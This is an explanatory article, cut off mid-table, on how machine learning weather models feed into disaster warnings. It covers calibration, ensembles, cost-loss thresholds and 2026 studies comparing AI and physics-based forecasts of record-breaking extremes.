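# Machine learning forecasts in disaster warnings: trust, calibration and accountability

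## How a forecast becomes a warning

A disaster warning is an official message that a dangerous event is coming or has begun and that people should act. Nearly every storm or flood warning is based on a forecast, a statement of what the weather or a river will probably do. For decades, those forecasts came from computer models that solve the equations of physics. Weather services and flood agencies now also use machine learning models, which learn from past records how present conditions lead to later ones. According to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center began the 2025 season by testing such models and were using them for live storms before it ended.

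When lives depend on a warning, it matters whether the probabilities behind it are sound, whether the people using them trust them too much or too little, and who is accountable if the warning fails. Judging any of this requires knowing who makes each decision, because a forecast model cannot issue a warning by itself.

Researchers call the sequence from measurement to response the warning chain. *Using value chain approaches to evaluate the end-to-end warning chain* (Hoffmann, Ebert and colleagues, 2023) depicts it as a row of mountains joined by bridges. Each mountain is a body of expertise, such as observing the weather, forecasting it, working out its effects or writing the warning, and the bridges are the communication from one group to the next. If that communication fails, even the best forecast is close to useless. Real chains are more complicated than the drawing because many organisations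 pass information in several directions at once.

### One storm, from aircraft to beach house

Hurricane Isaias crossed the Gulf in October 2026. Late on Wednesday, 7 October, an Air Force Reserve aircraft dropped an instrument package into the storm, and the winds it recorded led the National Hurricane Center to upgrade Isaias to a hurricane. A second aircraft, from the US ocean and atmosphere agency NOAA, then scanned the storm with radar. By 4 a.m. on Thursday, the forecaster on duty, Papin, estimated the strongest sustained winds at 80 miles an hour and explained the forecast for the next few days in the center's *Hurricane Isaias Discussion Number 7* (2026).

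The physics-based models forecast a track further west for Isaias than the machine learning models did. Papin kept the track close to the previous forecast and relied more on the average of a set of Google DeepMind forecasts and a corrected blend of several models, citing their record that season. Papin forecast winds of 110 miles an hour a day later, at the higher end of the guidance. An agency's official forecast is the one its forecasters issue after considering all the models and observations in this way. The Met Office's *What do meteorologists do?* describes a similar process at Britain's weather service, where staff compare models from several countries' centres and adjust the forecast where it differs from the actual weather.

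The hurricane center also decides on warnings for hurricane winds and, with local weather offices, for storm surge, the seawater that a storm pushes onto land. Both were already in force at 4 a.m. on Thursday. The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Isaias Advisory Number 12* (2026), issued on Friday morning, gave winds of 120 miles an hour and a surge of 6 to 9 feet above ground from the Alabama border to Grayton Beach, Florida. Its hurricane warning ran from Ocean Springs, Mississippi, to the far side of Bay County, Florida. A hurricane warning means that forecasters expect hurricane conditions *somewhere* within the area, so many people inside it may not experience them.

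The same advisory also predicted river flooding, some of it possibly significant. To forecast floods, somebody has to turn rain into river levels, and who does this varies by country. The *Warning Value Chain Glossary* describes national hydrological services, often part of a water or river ministry, that observe rivers, forecast their flow and warn of floods. In the United States, the weather service does this work itself. In England, the Met Office warns of heavy rain and the Environment Agency warns of river floods, so the two organisations have to agree on what is coming.

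Weather services and flood agencies usually leave evacuation orders to other officials. The hurricane center told people in the surge area to follow local officials' instructions, and those officials had to consider roads, hospitals and time as well as wind. ABC News reported in *Hurricane Isaias prompts evacuation orders for Florida, Alabama counties* (2026) that Alabama's governor, Kay Ivey, ordered visitors out of the coastal resorts on Thursday, while Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, ordered evacuations in seven counties. In Escambia, one of the seven, the emergency manager asked people on the barrier islands and in low-lying areas to leave.

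These messages travel by television, radio, social media and phone. In the United States, phone alerts go through a national gateway run by the Federal Emergency Management Agency. An authorised weather office, state or county writes the alert, chooses the area and sends it through the gateway to mobile carriers, which broadcast it from their towers. If a county official hesitates or draws the area too small, people at risk may get no alert on their phones, even if the forecast was good.

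The people who hear a warning make the final decision about whether to act on it. A reporter for WSB-TV's *Hurricane Isaias* (2026) went to Navarre Beach, Florida, on a Thursday and found dozens of people still on the sand. One woman was packing up because she feared losing power and being trapped. Another knew that the evacuation was mandatory but planned to stay because, she said, her house was brick and the traffic was already bad. Others had stayed through many hurricanes there.

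Isaias came ashore at Destin, about 25 miles along the coast, on Friday night. News From The States' *Hurricane Isaias brings wind, water and destruction* (2026) reported winds of 110 miles an hour and power cuts at hundreds of thousands of homes and businesses. The lead time, the time between issuing a warning and the event, was well over a day.

### Two kinds of model

Physics-based and machine learning models both start from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into boxes and solves equations for how air, heat and moisture move between them. It calculates conditions a few minutes ahead, then repeats the calculation from that result until it reaches the day being forecast. A global forecast made this way takes a supercomputer. Physics-based flood models similarly calculate how rain moves across the ground and down the river.

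A machine learning model contains few or no such equations. Engineers show it decades of past weather and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers until its predictions come close to what happened next. The model then uses the relationships it has learned to make a forecast from current conditions. Google's model for tropical cyclones, the family of storms that includes hurricanes, learned from nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and the records of nearly 5,000 past storms, according to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026).

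Most of that global data comes partly from physics-based models. Machine learning models usually train on reanalyses, reconstructions of past weather that scientists make by combining old observations with a physics-based model. In *AI in weather science*, the Met Office expects its supercomputer to remain as important as ever, because it will keep running physics-based forecasts and will also produce some of the training data for the AI-based ones.

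The two kinds of model use different methods, so they tend to make different errors. Hogsett, who oversees the science behind the hurricane center's operations, values having both for that reason. When they disagree, as they did over Isaias, the gap is a sign of uncertainty. However, it is harder to find out why a machine learning model produced a particular forecast. Hogsett calls this an area of active research, and Google DeepMind acknowledges that nobody yet fully understands how its model predicts cyclones from data as coarse as a 28-kilometre grid.

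### Why a thousand forecasts are better than one

Nobody can measure the atmosphere perfectly, and small errors at the start grow into large ones within days. Forecasters therefore run a model many times with slight variations. The set of forecasts is called an ensemble, and each forecast is a member. Forecasters are more confident when the members stay close together than when they spread out. The share of members that predict an event gives a rough probability of it. If 300 of 1,000 members predict hurricane winds in a town, the raw probability is 30%.

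Bryan Norcross, a hurricane specialist at Fox Weather, explains in *Thinking about El Niño, Hurricane Season 2026, and AI* that Google's system produces a fan of possible tracks and takes their average as its forecast. That forecast was one of the two aids Papin relied on. The average can mislead, however. If half the tracks go to Alabama and half to the Florida peninsula, the average track runs between them, where hardly any of the individual tracks go.

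Each member of a physics-based ensemble requires another run on a supercomputer, so weather centres have typically stopped at around 50. Machine learning models do most of their computing once, during training, and need little computing to run afterwards. They are tens of thousands of times faster than conventional methods, according to a Tech Monitor article about the Met Office's work. Google's cyclone model makes one 15-day forecast in less than a minute on a TPU, a chip that Google designed for machine learning. At a minute each, a thousand members would take about 17 hours on one chip, or ten minutes on a hundred chips running in parallel. Google ran 50 members in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026.

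The extra members matter most for rare outcomes. Suppose a storm has a 1% chance of strengthening violently just before landfall. In an ensemble of 50 independent members, there is about a 60% chance (0.99^50) that none will show this outcome. With 1,000 members, about ten should show it, and the chance that none does is less than one in 20,000. These figures assume that the model gives the outcome its true probability. If the model makes violent strengthening too rare, a larger ensemble will only estimate the wrong probability more precisely.

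### Where machine learning enters, and how far people follow it

Machine learning is used in the warning chain today mainly at the modelling step, where it gives forecasters one source of guidance among others. Some centres run both physics-based and machine learning ensembles. An article on Hurricane Melissa in *Newsletter #186* from the European weather centre, ECMWF, plots its two ensembles side by side. Other uses are still being tested. Meteorologists draft all of the Met Office's nearly 300 text products, and Bell's *The Met Office just taught AI to watch weather data* describes tests of whether AI could draft some of them, including the shipping forecast.

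Warnings still normally come from people, and national weather and flood agencies issue most of them. The Met Office says its meteorologists will remain part of the process, and Google DeepMind's own announcement refers readers to their national weather service for official warnings. The new models change the information these people use to decide, and so change the question of how far to follow it.

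Trust, reliance and trustworthiness are different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. *Trust* is an attitude, a willingness to believe that a forecast will turn out right, and surveys can measure it. The Met Office's *Confidence gap presents a potential challenge for AI weather forecasts* reports on the public's confidence in AI-based forecasts and suggests that it will take time to build, since people have decades of experience with the older kind. *Reliance* is acting on a forecast, as when a forecaster shifts a storm's predicted track towards a model's, or a family drives inland. *Trustworthiness* is a property of the forecasting system and depends on how good its forecasts are, regardless of how anyone feels about them.

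Any of the three often occurs without the others. The woman in the brick house may have believed the forecast completely and still not acted on it. A tourist who thinks the forecast is exaggerated may leave anyway because the hotel has closed. A forecaster with only ten minutes to spare may follow a model she doubts. A survey of trust is therefore weak evidence of what people will do in a storm, and their actions are weak evidence of what they believe. Appropriate reliance means following a system as far as its record justifies, and overtrust means relying on it more than that.

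Meteorologists call a forecast calibrated if events happen as often as its probabilities imply. For example, rain should fall on about 30% of the days forecast to have a 30% chance of rain. Researchers who study how people work with machines also use "calibrated trust" to mean trust that matches what a system can do. Below, calibration refers only to forecasts.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

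A warning system's record is partly a count of its outcomes. A yes-or-no warning has four possible outcomes. Suppose that a flood agency decides each day, for 1,000 days, whether to warn a town that its river may flood.

| | Flood | No flood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | 12 (hits) | 18 (false alarms) | 30 |
| **No warning** | 3 (misses) | 967 (correct silences) | 970 |
| **Total** | 15 | 985 | 1,000 |

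The detection rate, which some papers call recall, is the share of floods that came with a warning, here 12 out of 15, or 80%. The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that no flood followed, here 18 out of 30, or 60%. The agency's critics and defenders can each cite whichever figure supports their case.

The false alarm *ratio* is easily confused with the false alarm *rate*, which divides the same 18 false alarms by the 985 days without a flood and comes to less than 2%. Plain accuracy is misleading, because the agency was right on 979 days out of 1,000, but an agency that never warned anyone would have been right on 985.

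The counts also depend on the scoring rules. A warning that arrives after water has reached the street may count as a hit or a miss, depending on those rules. If a warning covers ten towns and only one floods, the agency may record a single hit, while people in the other nine remember a false alarm. Isaias came ashore inside the hurricane warning area, which makes that warning a hit, but a family near the edge of the area may have boarded up its windows and then had only an evening of rain.

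An agency can trade one kind of error for another by moving its warning threshold, the probability or forecast level at which it issues a warning. Lowering the threshold would turn some of the three misses into hits and some of the 967 correct decisions not to warn into false alarms.

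## Theory: when a probability justifies a warning

The best warning threshold depends on whether the stated probabilities are right and on what a warning costs compared with the harm it prevents. Statisticians and meteorologists have worked out both parts, mostly with simplified examples. This section again uses the example of the flood agency with 15 floods in 1,000 days.

### What calibration means

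Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen, has an exact definition. Let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The forecast is calibrated if, for every probability p,

E[Y | stated probability = p] = p

where E[...] means the average over all such cases. It follows that nobody can judge calibration from one forecast. If a river floods after a 30% forecast, the forecast was not wrong, and it would not have been wrong if the river had stayed in its banks.

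Forecasters test calibration with a reliability diagram. They sort past forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and plot one point for each bin. The point's horizontal position is the average stated probability, and its height is the share of cases in which the event happened. If the forecasts are calibrated, the points lie on or near the diagonal. A point above the diagonal means the event happened more often than forecast, and a point below it means the event happened less often.

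The choice of bins can change the diagram a great deal. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, drew it for one set of daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins, and the three curves looked drastically different. In their method, an algorithm chooses the bins, assuming that events do not become rarer as the stated probability rises. The method also draws a band around the diagonal to show how far the points of a perfectly calibrated forecast might stray by chance.

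Chance variation makes probability forecasts of rare events hard to check. Suppose the agency has often stated a 4% chance of flooding and suspects that the true figure is 6%. Even if the cases were independent, it would need about 400 such forecasts before a gap of two percentage points was twice the typical chance variation. At ten such forecasts a year, that would take 40 years.

### Sharpness and the Brier score

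A calibrated forecast can still be useless for deciding when to warn. A forecaster who knew only that a town floods on 15 days in 1,000 could state a probability of 1.5% every day. Her forecast would be perfectly calibrated over those 1,000 days, and her reliability diagram would consist of a single point on the diagonal. But she would give the same probability on the day before a flood as on any other day.

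Her forecast lacks sharpness, which means concentration on a narrow range of outcomes. For a yes-or-no event, probabilities near 0% or 100% are sharp. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so a forecaster can be very sharp and very wrong. Forecasters usually aim to be as sharp as possible while remaining calibrated, as do Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*.

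The Brier score measures both qualities at once. It is the average, over many forecasts, of the squared difference between the stated probability (from 0 to 1) and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower is better. The example below covers three days with one flood and compares a forecaster with some skill to one who states the average probability, one in three, every day.

| Day | Skilled forecast | Outcome | Penalty | Penalty for stating 1/3 |
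|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 80% | Flood | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Tuesday | 30% | No flood | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Wednesday | 10% | No flood | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| **Mean** | | | **0.05** | **0.22** |

The Brier score is proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability she believes. Dimitriadis and colleagues split the mean score into a term for miscalibration, minus a term for how well the forecast separates events from non-events, plus a term for how uncertain the events were. The constant forecast of 1.5% has no miscalibration and doesn't separate events from non-events, so its score equals the uncertainty term, 0.0148. A forecaster who ruled out floods by stating 0% every day would score 0.0150, which is hardly worse. For rare events, a low Brier score is therefore weak evidence that a forecast is safe to use for warnings.

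### The cost-loss rule

Suppose that protecting the town costs C and that an unprotected town loses L if the river floods. Suppose also that protection prevents the whole loss. If the agency warns and people act, the cost is C whether or not the flood comes. If it does not warn, the loss is L with probability p and nothing otherwise, or p × L on average. Warning is cheaper on average when

p × L > C, or p > C/L.

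The best warning threshold is therefore C/L. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) applies the same reasoning to a regional governor deciding whether to evacuate a coastal city, where C is the cost of the evacuation.

Suppose acting costs $1 million (C) and failing to act before a disaster loses $20 million (L), so the threshold, C/L, is 5%. At a probability of 4%, the expected loss from doing nothing is $800,000, which is less than the cost of acting. At 6% it is $1.2 million, which is more than that cost, so the agency should warn. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a machine learning ensemble from Google DeepMind, describes C/L ratios of roughly 1% to 20% as more typical for severe events.

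A low threshold produces many false alarms, even when the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Suppose the events the agency warns of have an average forecast probability of 20%. If the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, floods follow 20 of every 100 warnings, and the false alarm ratio is 80%. Those 100 warnings cost $100 million and prevent $400 million of losses, so they are worth issuing despite the false alarms. To judge calibration from the false alarm ratio, one also needs to know the probabilities the agency acted on.

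A sharper forecast would reduce false alarms at the same threshold. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) consider a case where every stated probability from 0% to 100% is equally common. With a 5% threshold, the false alarm ratio would be about 48%. Real flood forecasts are rarely so sharp, and most of their probabilities above 5% will be only slightly above it.

The rule can also be used to value a warning record. In the town's counts given earlier, the agency issued 30 warnings, which cost $30 million, and missed three floods, which cost $60 million, for a total of $90 million. Never warning would have cost $300 million, warning every day $1 billion, and a perfect forecast $15 million. Compared with never warning, the agency therefore saved $210 million of a possible $285 million, or 74%. Palmer and Richardson call this fraction the potential economic value of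 a forecast.

The value of a forecast depends heavily on who is using it. A single forecast gives only a yes or a no, which users cannot adjust to their own threshold for acting. An ensemble gives a probability, which each user can compare with that threshold. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports that, for unusually warm conditions one day ahead, a single machine learning forecast had value only at cost-loss ratios from about 0.06 to 0.56, while the ensemble had value from 0.01 to 0.71. A user with a 5% threshold (a cost-loss ratio of 0.05) would therefore have gained nothing from the single forecast.

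The Brier skill score measures the improvement in the Brier score over always forecasting the long-run average. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) notes that this skill score equals the average economic value over all users only if their cost-loss ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Users of disaster warnings mostly have low ratios, so the model with the better skill score may be less useful to them.

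### When the stated probability is wrong

Suppose the forecast gives a 4% chance of flooding, but the town floods on 6% of such occasions. An agency with a 5% threshold doesn't issue a warning when it should. Over 100 such occasions, the town suffers six floods and loses $120 million, when protecting itself every time would have cost $100 million in total. The agency applied its rule correctly, and no single flood would reveal that the forecast probability was too low.

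A large error in a forecast probability may do no harm. If the forecast gives 40% and the true figure is 60%, an agency with a warning threshold below 40% issues a warning either way. Miscalibration leads to lost money or lives only when it moves a probability across the threshold, so an agency most needs to know how well calibrated the forecasts are near that threshold.

Mylne's *Decision-Making from Probability Forecasts using Calculations of Forecast Value* proposes dealing with miscalibration by choosing the warning threshold from the forecast's past record. The threshold is the stated probability at which acting would have saved the most. An agency that knew its forecast was a third too low at this level could warn at a stated 3.3% and do as well as with a calibrated forecast. In Mylne's view, this removes any need to calibrate. However, the method requires a long enough record from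 the same model. An agency that adopts a new machine learning model, or retrains an old one, may have very few floods from which to find the new threshold.

For related reasons, researchers are cautious about using the formula directly. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) gives C/L as the best threshold for a perfectly calibrated forecast, but the study measured the value available at a range of thresholds instead of adopting C/L as an operating threshold.

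### Costs, lives and other people

The cost-loss rule requires values for C and L, which are hard to find in practice. In *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, Raeth and Ludwig looked for real weather decisions with published cost functions and found none, possibly because they are often commercially or politically sensitive. The review *The economic value of weather forecasts* covers 175 journal articles and 15 policy reports, and its estimates of benefit span several orders of magnitude even within a single subsector. If the loss in the example could be anywhere from $5 million to $50 million, the right threshold could range from 20% down to 2%.

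Much of the loss in a disaster is death and injury. Palmer and Richardson accept that the loss includes human suffering, but the calculation needs a number for it. Many people would object to choosing one, but any warning threshold implies one. Suppose that the unprotected flood would kill two people and do no other damage. If the agency warns at 5%, it in effect values each life at $10 million, and if it waits for 10%, it values each at $5 million.

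The rule also minimises only the average loss, and a town may care more about avoiding ruin. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, considers a month of daily forecasts of a hazard that occurs on one day in 30, with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1. The average loss was lowest with false alarms on 8% of the days without the hazard, while losses in the worst months were lowest with false alarms on 23% of those days. A community that could not recover from one unprotected disaster therefore has a reason to accept more false alarms than the rule allows.

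A public warning also goes to many people with different costs. When Rodwell (2020), of the European weather centre, collected people's probability thresholds for leisure decisions, the answers ranged from 0%, for someone who loves beaches in any weather, to 70%, for someone who hates sitting in the rain with three children. People's circumstances vary at least as much in an evacuation. A healthy couple with a car can leave easily, while moving a hospital's patients may endanger some of them. Roulston and Smith point out that any yes-or-no warning contains a hidden assumption about the users' costs. They would have forecasters state the probability and leave the decision to others. That suits a port or a hospital with its own emergency planner, but a county official still has to decide whether to order everyone out.

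Finally, the rule treats each warning as a separate event, as if a false alarm had no effect on how people respond to the next warning. Roulston and Smith drop this assumption. In their simplest version, every forecast probability is equally common, protection costs almost nothing compared with the loss, and the share of people who comply equals the warning threshold. The standard rule would set the threshold close to zero. At a threshold of 5%, nearly every event gets a warning, but only 5% of people act on it. The share of the loss avoided is the compliance rate multiplied by the share of events that get a warning, which is t × (1 − t²) at a threshold t. This is greatest at a threshold of about 58%, where people avoid 38% of the loss, compared with 5% at the 5% threshold.

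The result is close to the 60% that the Met Office then used for its early warnings of severe weather, and Roulston and Smith suggest that imperfect compliance might justify that figure. The case is weaker in more realistic versions of their model. When high probabilities are rare, as they are for extreme events, and people strongly dislike false alarms, raising the threshold reduces the average cost by less than 5%. They also assumed the link between false alarms and compliance instead of measuring it, and described it as poorly understood.

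The same assumption can affect the choice of model. Olivetti, Messori and colleagues, in *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes*, add penalties for losses that build on one another and for trust lost through repeated false alarms. They compared a physics-based model with a machine learning model, both from the European centre. In some southern European cities, the physics-based model was more useful where protection was cheap, because it was more sensitive to possible events. The machine learning model raised fewer false alarms and was more useful where protection was expensive.

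### Calibration for extremes

Most days are ordinary, so they dominate any overall test of calibration. A forecast can therefore pass the test and still be wrong about the few days that matter most for warnings. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) defines a separate standard for these cases, with two parts called occurrence and severity.

Suppose the town floods when the river passes 5 metres. Occurrence concerns how often this happens. If the stated probabilities of passing 5 metres add up to 20 over a long period, the river should pass that level about 20 times. If it does so 30 times, the ratio of actual to expected events is 1.5, and the probabilities were too low overall. Severity concerns how far the river rises once it has passed 5 metres. If the forecasts imply that half of those floods will also pass 6 metres, about half of them should.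 The formal definition requires both parts to hold as the threshold rises towards the most extreme values possible. In practice, researchers check a series of increasingly high thresholds.

A forecast might meet only one part of this standard, for example by predicting the right number of floods but making the worst of them far too small, so that the agency warns on the right days but evacuates too few streets. A good score does not rule out this error. Allen and colleagues extend an earlier proof that no proper score can distinguish the true distribution from a forecast with the wrong tail. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) suggests that developers instead measure the error in the tail during training and add it to the penalty that the model learns to reduce.

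Few developers of hazard models check even ordinary calibration. Farajpoor and Narimani (2026), in *Geospatial foundation models and deep learning for climate resilience*, reviewed 137 studies that applied AI to floods, fires, heat and other hazards, and found only two that reported explicitly calibrated probabilities. They recommend checking flood maps on events or regions the model has not seen, at the thresholds people will use for action.

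### Spread and error

Weather centres often use a quicker check for ensembles, the spread-skill ratio. This is the typical spread of the members around their average, divided by the typical error of that average. A calibrated ensemble should have a ratio of about 1. If the members of a river forecast usually lie about 20 centimetres from their average, and that average usually misses the true level by 40 centimetres, the ratio is 0.5 and the ensemble is overconfident. A ratio above 1 suggests that the ensemble is too uncertain.

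A spread-to-error ratio of 1 does not show that an ensemble is reliable, or that events given a 5% probability happen 5% of the time. An ensemble can be too narrow in some situations and too wide in others and still have a ratio of 1 on average. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, prove that spread and error can also match when each member's weather varies too much or too little over time. A constant bias increases the error, which makes the ensemble look overconfident even though its spread may be right. Dirkson and Buehner warn that centres can make their forecasts worse by adjusting their models to improve this ratio. A ratio far from 1 is still a useful sign of a problem.

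### Judging only the disasters

The public tends to judge forecasts only after a disaster. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, show why this gives the wrong answer. They simulated 10,000 outcomes, each made up of a part that a good forecaster could know and a part due to chance. One forecaster made the best possible use of the knowable part. Another always stated the long-run average. A third, the "extremist", always added a large constant to the best forecast.

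| Forecaster | Average error, all cases | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Long-run average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist was by far the worst forecaster over all cases but the best among the extreme outcomes alone. Extreme outcomes are partly due to bad luck that no forecaster could have foreseen, so even ideal forecasts look too low when we judge them only on those outcomes.

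An agency that warned the town every day would also have caught all 15 floods. An inquiry that examined only those floods would find a perfect record and might rate this agency above the one that missed three, although daily warnings would have cost $1 billion instead of $90 million. Forecasters who expect to be judged this way have a reason to exaggerate. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) observes that exaggeration carries no penalty as long as no disaster happens, because nobody evaluates the forecast.

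The remedy is to group cases by forecast rather than by outcome, as a reliability diagram does. Wessel and colleagues avoid selecting cases by outcome in their study of extreme heat by fixing temperature thresholds in advance and scoring every forecast against them, including those for days that turned out to be mild. An inquiry into a missed flood would apply the same principle by examining every occasion on which the agency had similar information.

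### Judging a forecast by its decisions

Miscalibration matters only when it affects a decision, so some researchers test whether it does. A forecast is decision-calibrated if the losses a user expects when acting on it match the losses that follow. Raeth and Ludwig call the difference between the two the cost gap.

In the earlier example, the forecast gave 4% on 100 occasions and the agency stayed silent. It expected to lose $80 million (4% of $20 million, 100 times) but lost $120 million, a gap of $40 million. When the forecast gave 40% and the true probability was 60%, the agency warned and paid the $1 million it expected each time. The gap was zero, even though the forecast was further from the true probability. A small gap is not enough, because an agency that warned every day would also know its costs exactly. Raeth and Ludwig therefore look for both a small gap and low actual costs.

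One study compared a physics-based ensemble with a machine learning one, using 2021 forecasts for Europe and its own cost functions. The two performed similarly on standard measures of temperature forecasts 15 days ahead. But in decisions about protecting crops from frost, the machine learning model's cost gap was up to 19% smaller than the physics-based ensemble's for hardy crops and up to 15% larger for sensitive ones. The two cases differed only in the temperature at which the crop was damaged and the relative cost of protecting it.

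Decision calibration is also easier to achieve than full calibration when a forecast covers many outcomes at once, such as the water depth in every street. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) proves that decision calibration is enough to justify acting as if the forecast were true, because no other policy has a better worst case. The guarantee applies only to users whose losses the developers have taken into account. A forecast that meets the standard for an agency that acts at a 5% chance of flooding may fail it for a hospital that moves its patients only at 40%.

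## Tests on past events: extreme weather and cyclones

Researchers can test a forecasting model by starting it from the weather of a past date, running it forward and comparing the result with what happened. Ideally, they use dates that were not in its training data. In 2026, two large tests of this kind reached opposite conclusions about record-breaking weather. Such weather matters especially for warnings because communities tend to prepare for the extremes they remember.

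### The records of 2018 and 2020

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared three machine learning models (GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei and Fuxi from Fudan University) with the physics-based model HRES. HRES is the single high-resolution forecast that the European weather centre runs alongside its ensemble.

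The researchers divided the world's land into cells about 28 kilometres across. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in a reanalysis of 1979 to 2017, the period that supplied nearly all of the models' training data. Any later value beyond those limits counted as a record. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020. The totals are high because one heatwave can break the record in many neighbouring cells, and again twelve hours later.

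Over all days of 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi forecast temperature more accurately than HRES at most lead times, and all three machine learning models forecast wind more accurately. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had smaller errors at nearly every lead time. Its advantage was greatest in the first few days of the forecast, and the same pattern appeared in 2018.

The amount by which the machine learning models underestimated a record also grew almost linearly with the margin over the old record, as if each model had a soft ceiling near the highest local value in its training data. HRES underestimated large heat and wind records only mildly. The machine learning models also forecast too few records and tended to miss the same ones, so a forecaster who sees several of them agree should not treat them as independent evidence.

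Zhang and colleagues concluded that machine learning models need more testing before early warnings can rely on them alone, and that weather centres should keep running physics-based models alongside them.

Judging forecasts only on extreme outcomes favours those that exaggerate, which is the forecaster's dilemma described earlier. Because of this problem, Zhang and colleagues ran two further checks. In the first, they counted false alarms as well as misses and varied the threshold for treating a forecast as predicting a record. At any given detection rate, HRES had a lower false alarm ratio than GraphCast. In the second, they kept only the cases where both HRES and GraphCast forecast a record, which left far fewer events, and HRES was again more accurate.

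### An average against a single run

In October 2026, Wessel and colleagues argued that the comparison was unequal. Developers train models such as GraphCast to minimise squared error, which is lowest when the forecast is the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose today's conditions lead to 36°C half the time and 42°C half the time, and the local record is 41°C. A forecast of 39°C has a squared error of 9 either way. A forecast of 42°C has a squared error of 0 or 36, which averages 18. Training therefore pushes the model towards 39°C, which is below the record, even though there is a 50% chance of breaking it. HRES is a single run of a physics-based model, so it forecasts either 36°C or 42°C and predicts a record about half the time.

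Averaging over possible outcomes explains why the machine learning models forecast too few records, but it explains their larger errors less well. If 36°C and 42°C are equally likely, a model that averages them forecasts 39°C. When the day reaches 42°C, that forecast is wrong by 3 degrees. A run picked at random is wrong by 0 or 6 degrees, which is also 3 on average, but its average squared error is larger. HRES, a single run, did better than a random one. On record days in 2022, it was above the European ensemble's average more than 80% of the time, whereas an ordinary member should be above it about half the time. Wessel and colleagues attribute this to the lack of averaging in a single run. HRES also had a finer grid than the ensemble that year, about 9 kilometres against 18, and the reference data came from the same fine-grid model. Either could have helped it on records.

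Comparing ensembles is a fairer test, because every model then gives a range of possible outcomes. Wessel and colleagues compared the European physics-based ensemble with two machine learning ensembles from Google, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, the operational version of GenCast. The forecasts covered heat over land in 2022, up to five days ahead. They also included a version of the European ensemble with a statistical correction based on its errors in 2018 and 2019, because most weather services correct their raw forecasts in a similar way.

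| | European ensemble | European ensemble, corrected | WeatherGen | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Heat records above every member** | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| **Ratio of observed to forecast records, three days ahead** | 1.48 | 0.72 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.97 |
| **Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead** | (baseline) | 14% | 21% | 24% |

The ratio in the second row measures the occurrence part of tail calibration. Records happened 48% more often than the European ensemble's probabilities implied. If the same ratio held at low probabilities, events given a 4% chance would happen about 6% of the time. This is the error that kept the flood agency from issuing a warning in the earlier example.

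The first row is the most striking but needs the most careful reading, because it also covers only days when a record was broken. The corrected European ensemble did as well as WeatherNext 2 on that measure, partly because it forecast too many records. The other two rows cover every day, and the machine learning ensembles did best on both.

During the European heatwave of July 2022, every member of the European ensemble forecast a lower temperature for London than the city reached, both 36 and 12 hours before the hottest day. The machine learning ensembles still gave the temperature London reached a substantial probability at both times. They were not always closer, however, as their first forecasts for Brussels were too hot, though later ones corrected the error.

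The result depends partly on which reconstruction of the weather the forecasts are scored against. Researchers use reconstructions because there isn't a thermometer in every 28-kilometre cell. Wessel and colleagues mainly used the European centre's operational analysis, which contained 795,818 heat records in 2022. The reanalysis that Zhang and colleagues used for most of their tests contained 622,799, and only 317,268 records appeared in both. When scored against the reanalysis, the two machine learning ensembles lost most of their advantage, and three days ahead the European ensemble had the better Brier score for records.

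Wessel and colleagues therefore turned to measurements from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 again beat the European ensemble, with a Brier score for records that was 10% better at three days ahead and 19% better at three and a half days. But the gap in missed records shrank, and every ensemble missed at least half of them. Between 50% and 52% of station records lay above every member of the machine learning ensembles, against 62–63% for the European one. The station figures are the better guide for an agency that has to warn a particular town.

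The study covers only heat extremes in 2022, and the European centre has since moved its ensemble to a finer grid. Temperature also varies smoothly from place to place, unlike rain or gusts. Zhang and colleagues had expected machine learning ensembles to share the weakness of the single forecasts, since both learn from the same past weather. In this study, any such weakness was too small to make them perform worse than the physics-based ensemble.

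### The same records under different scores

Zhang then joined three other statisticians to find out why studies of extremes kept producing conflicting results. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested HRES, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora on the records of 2022. They started all four models from the same data and compared the forecasts with the same reference.

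HRES generally ranked first when the researchers measured errors only on record days, but it ranked last at longer lead times under a score that covers all days and can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. A count of hits, misses and false alarms at lead times from one to ten days explains the difference.

| | Detection rate, heat | False alarm ratio, heat | Detection rate, wind | False alarm ratio, wind |
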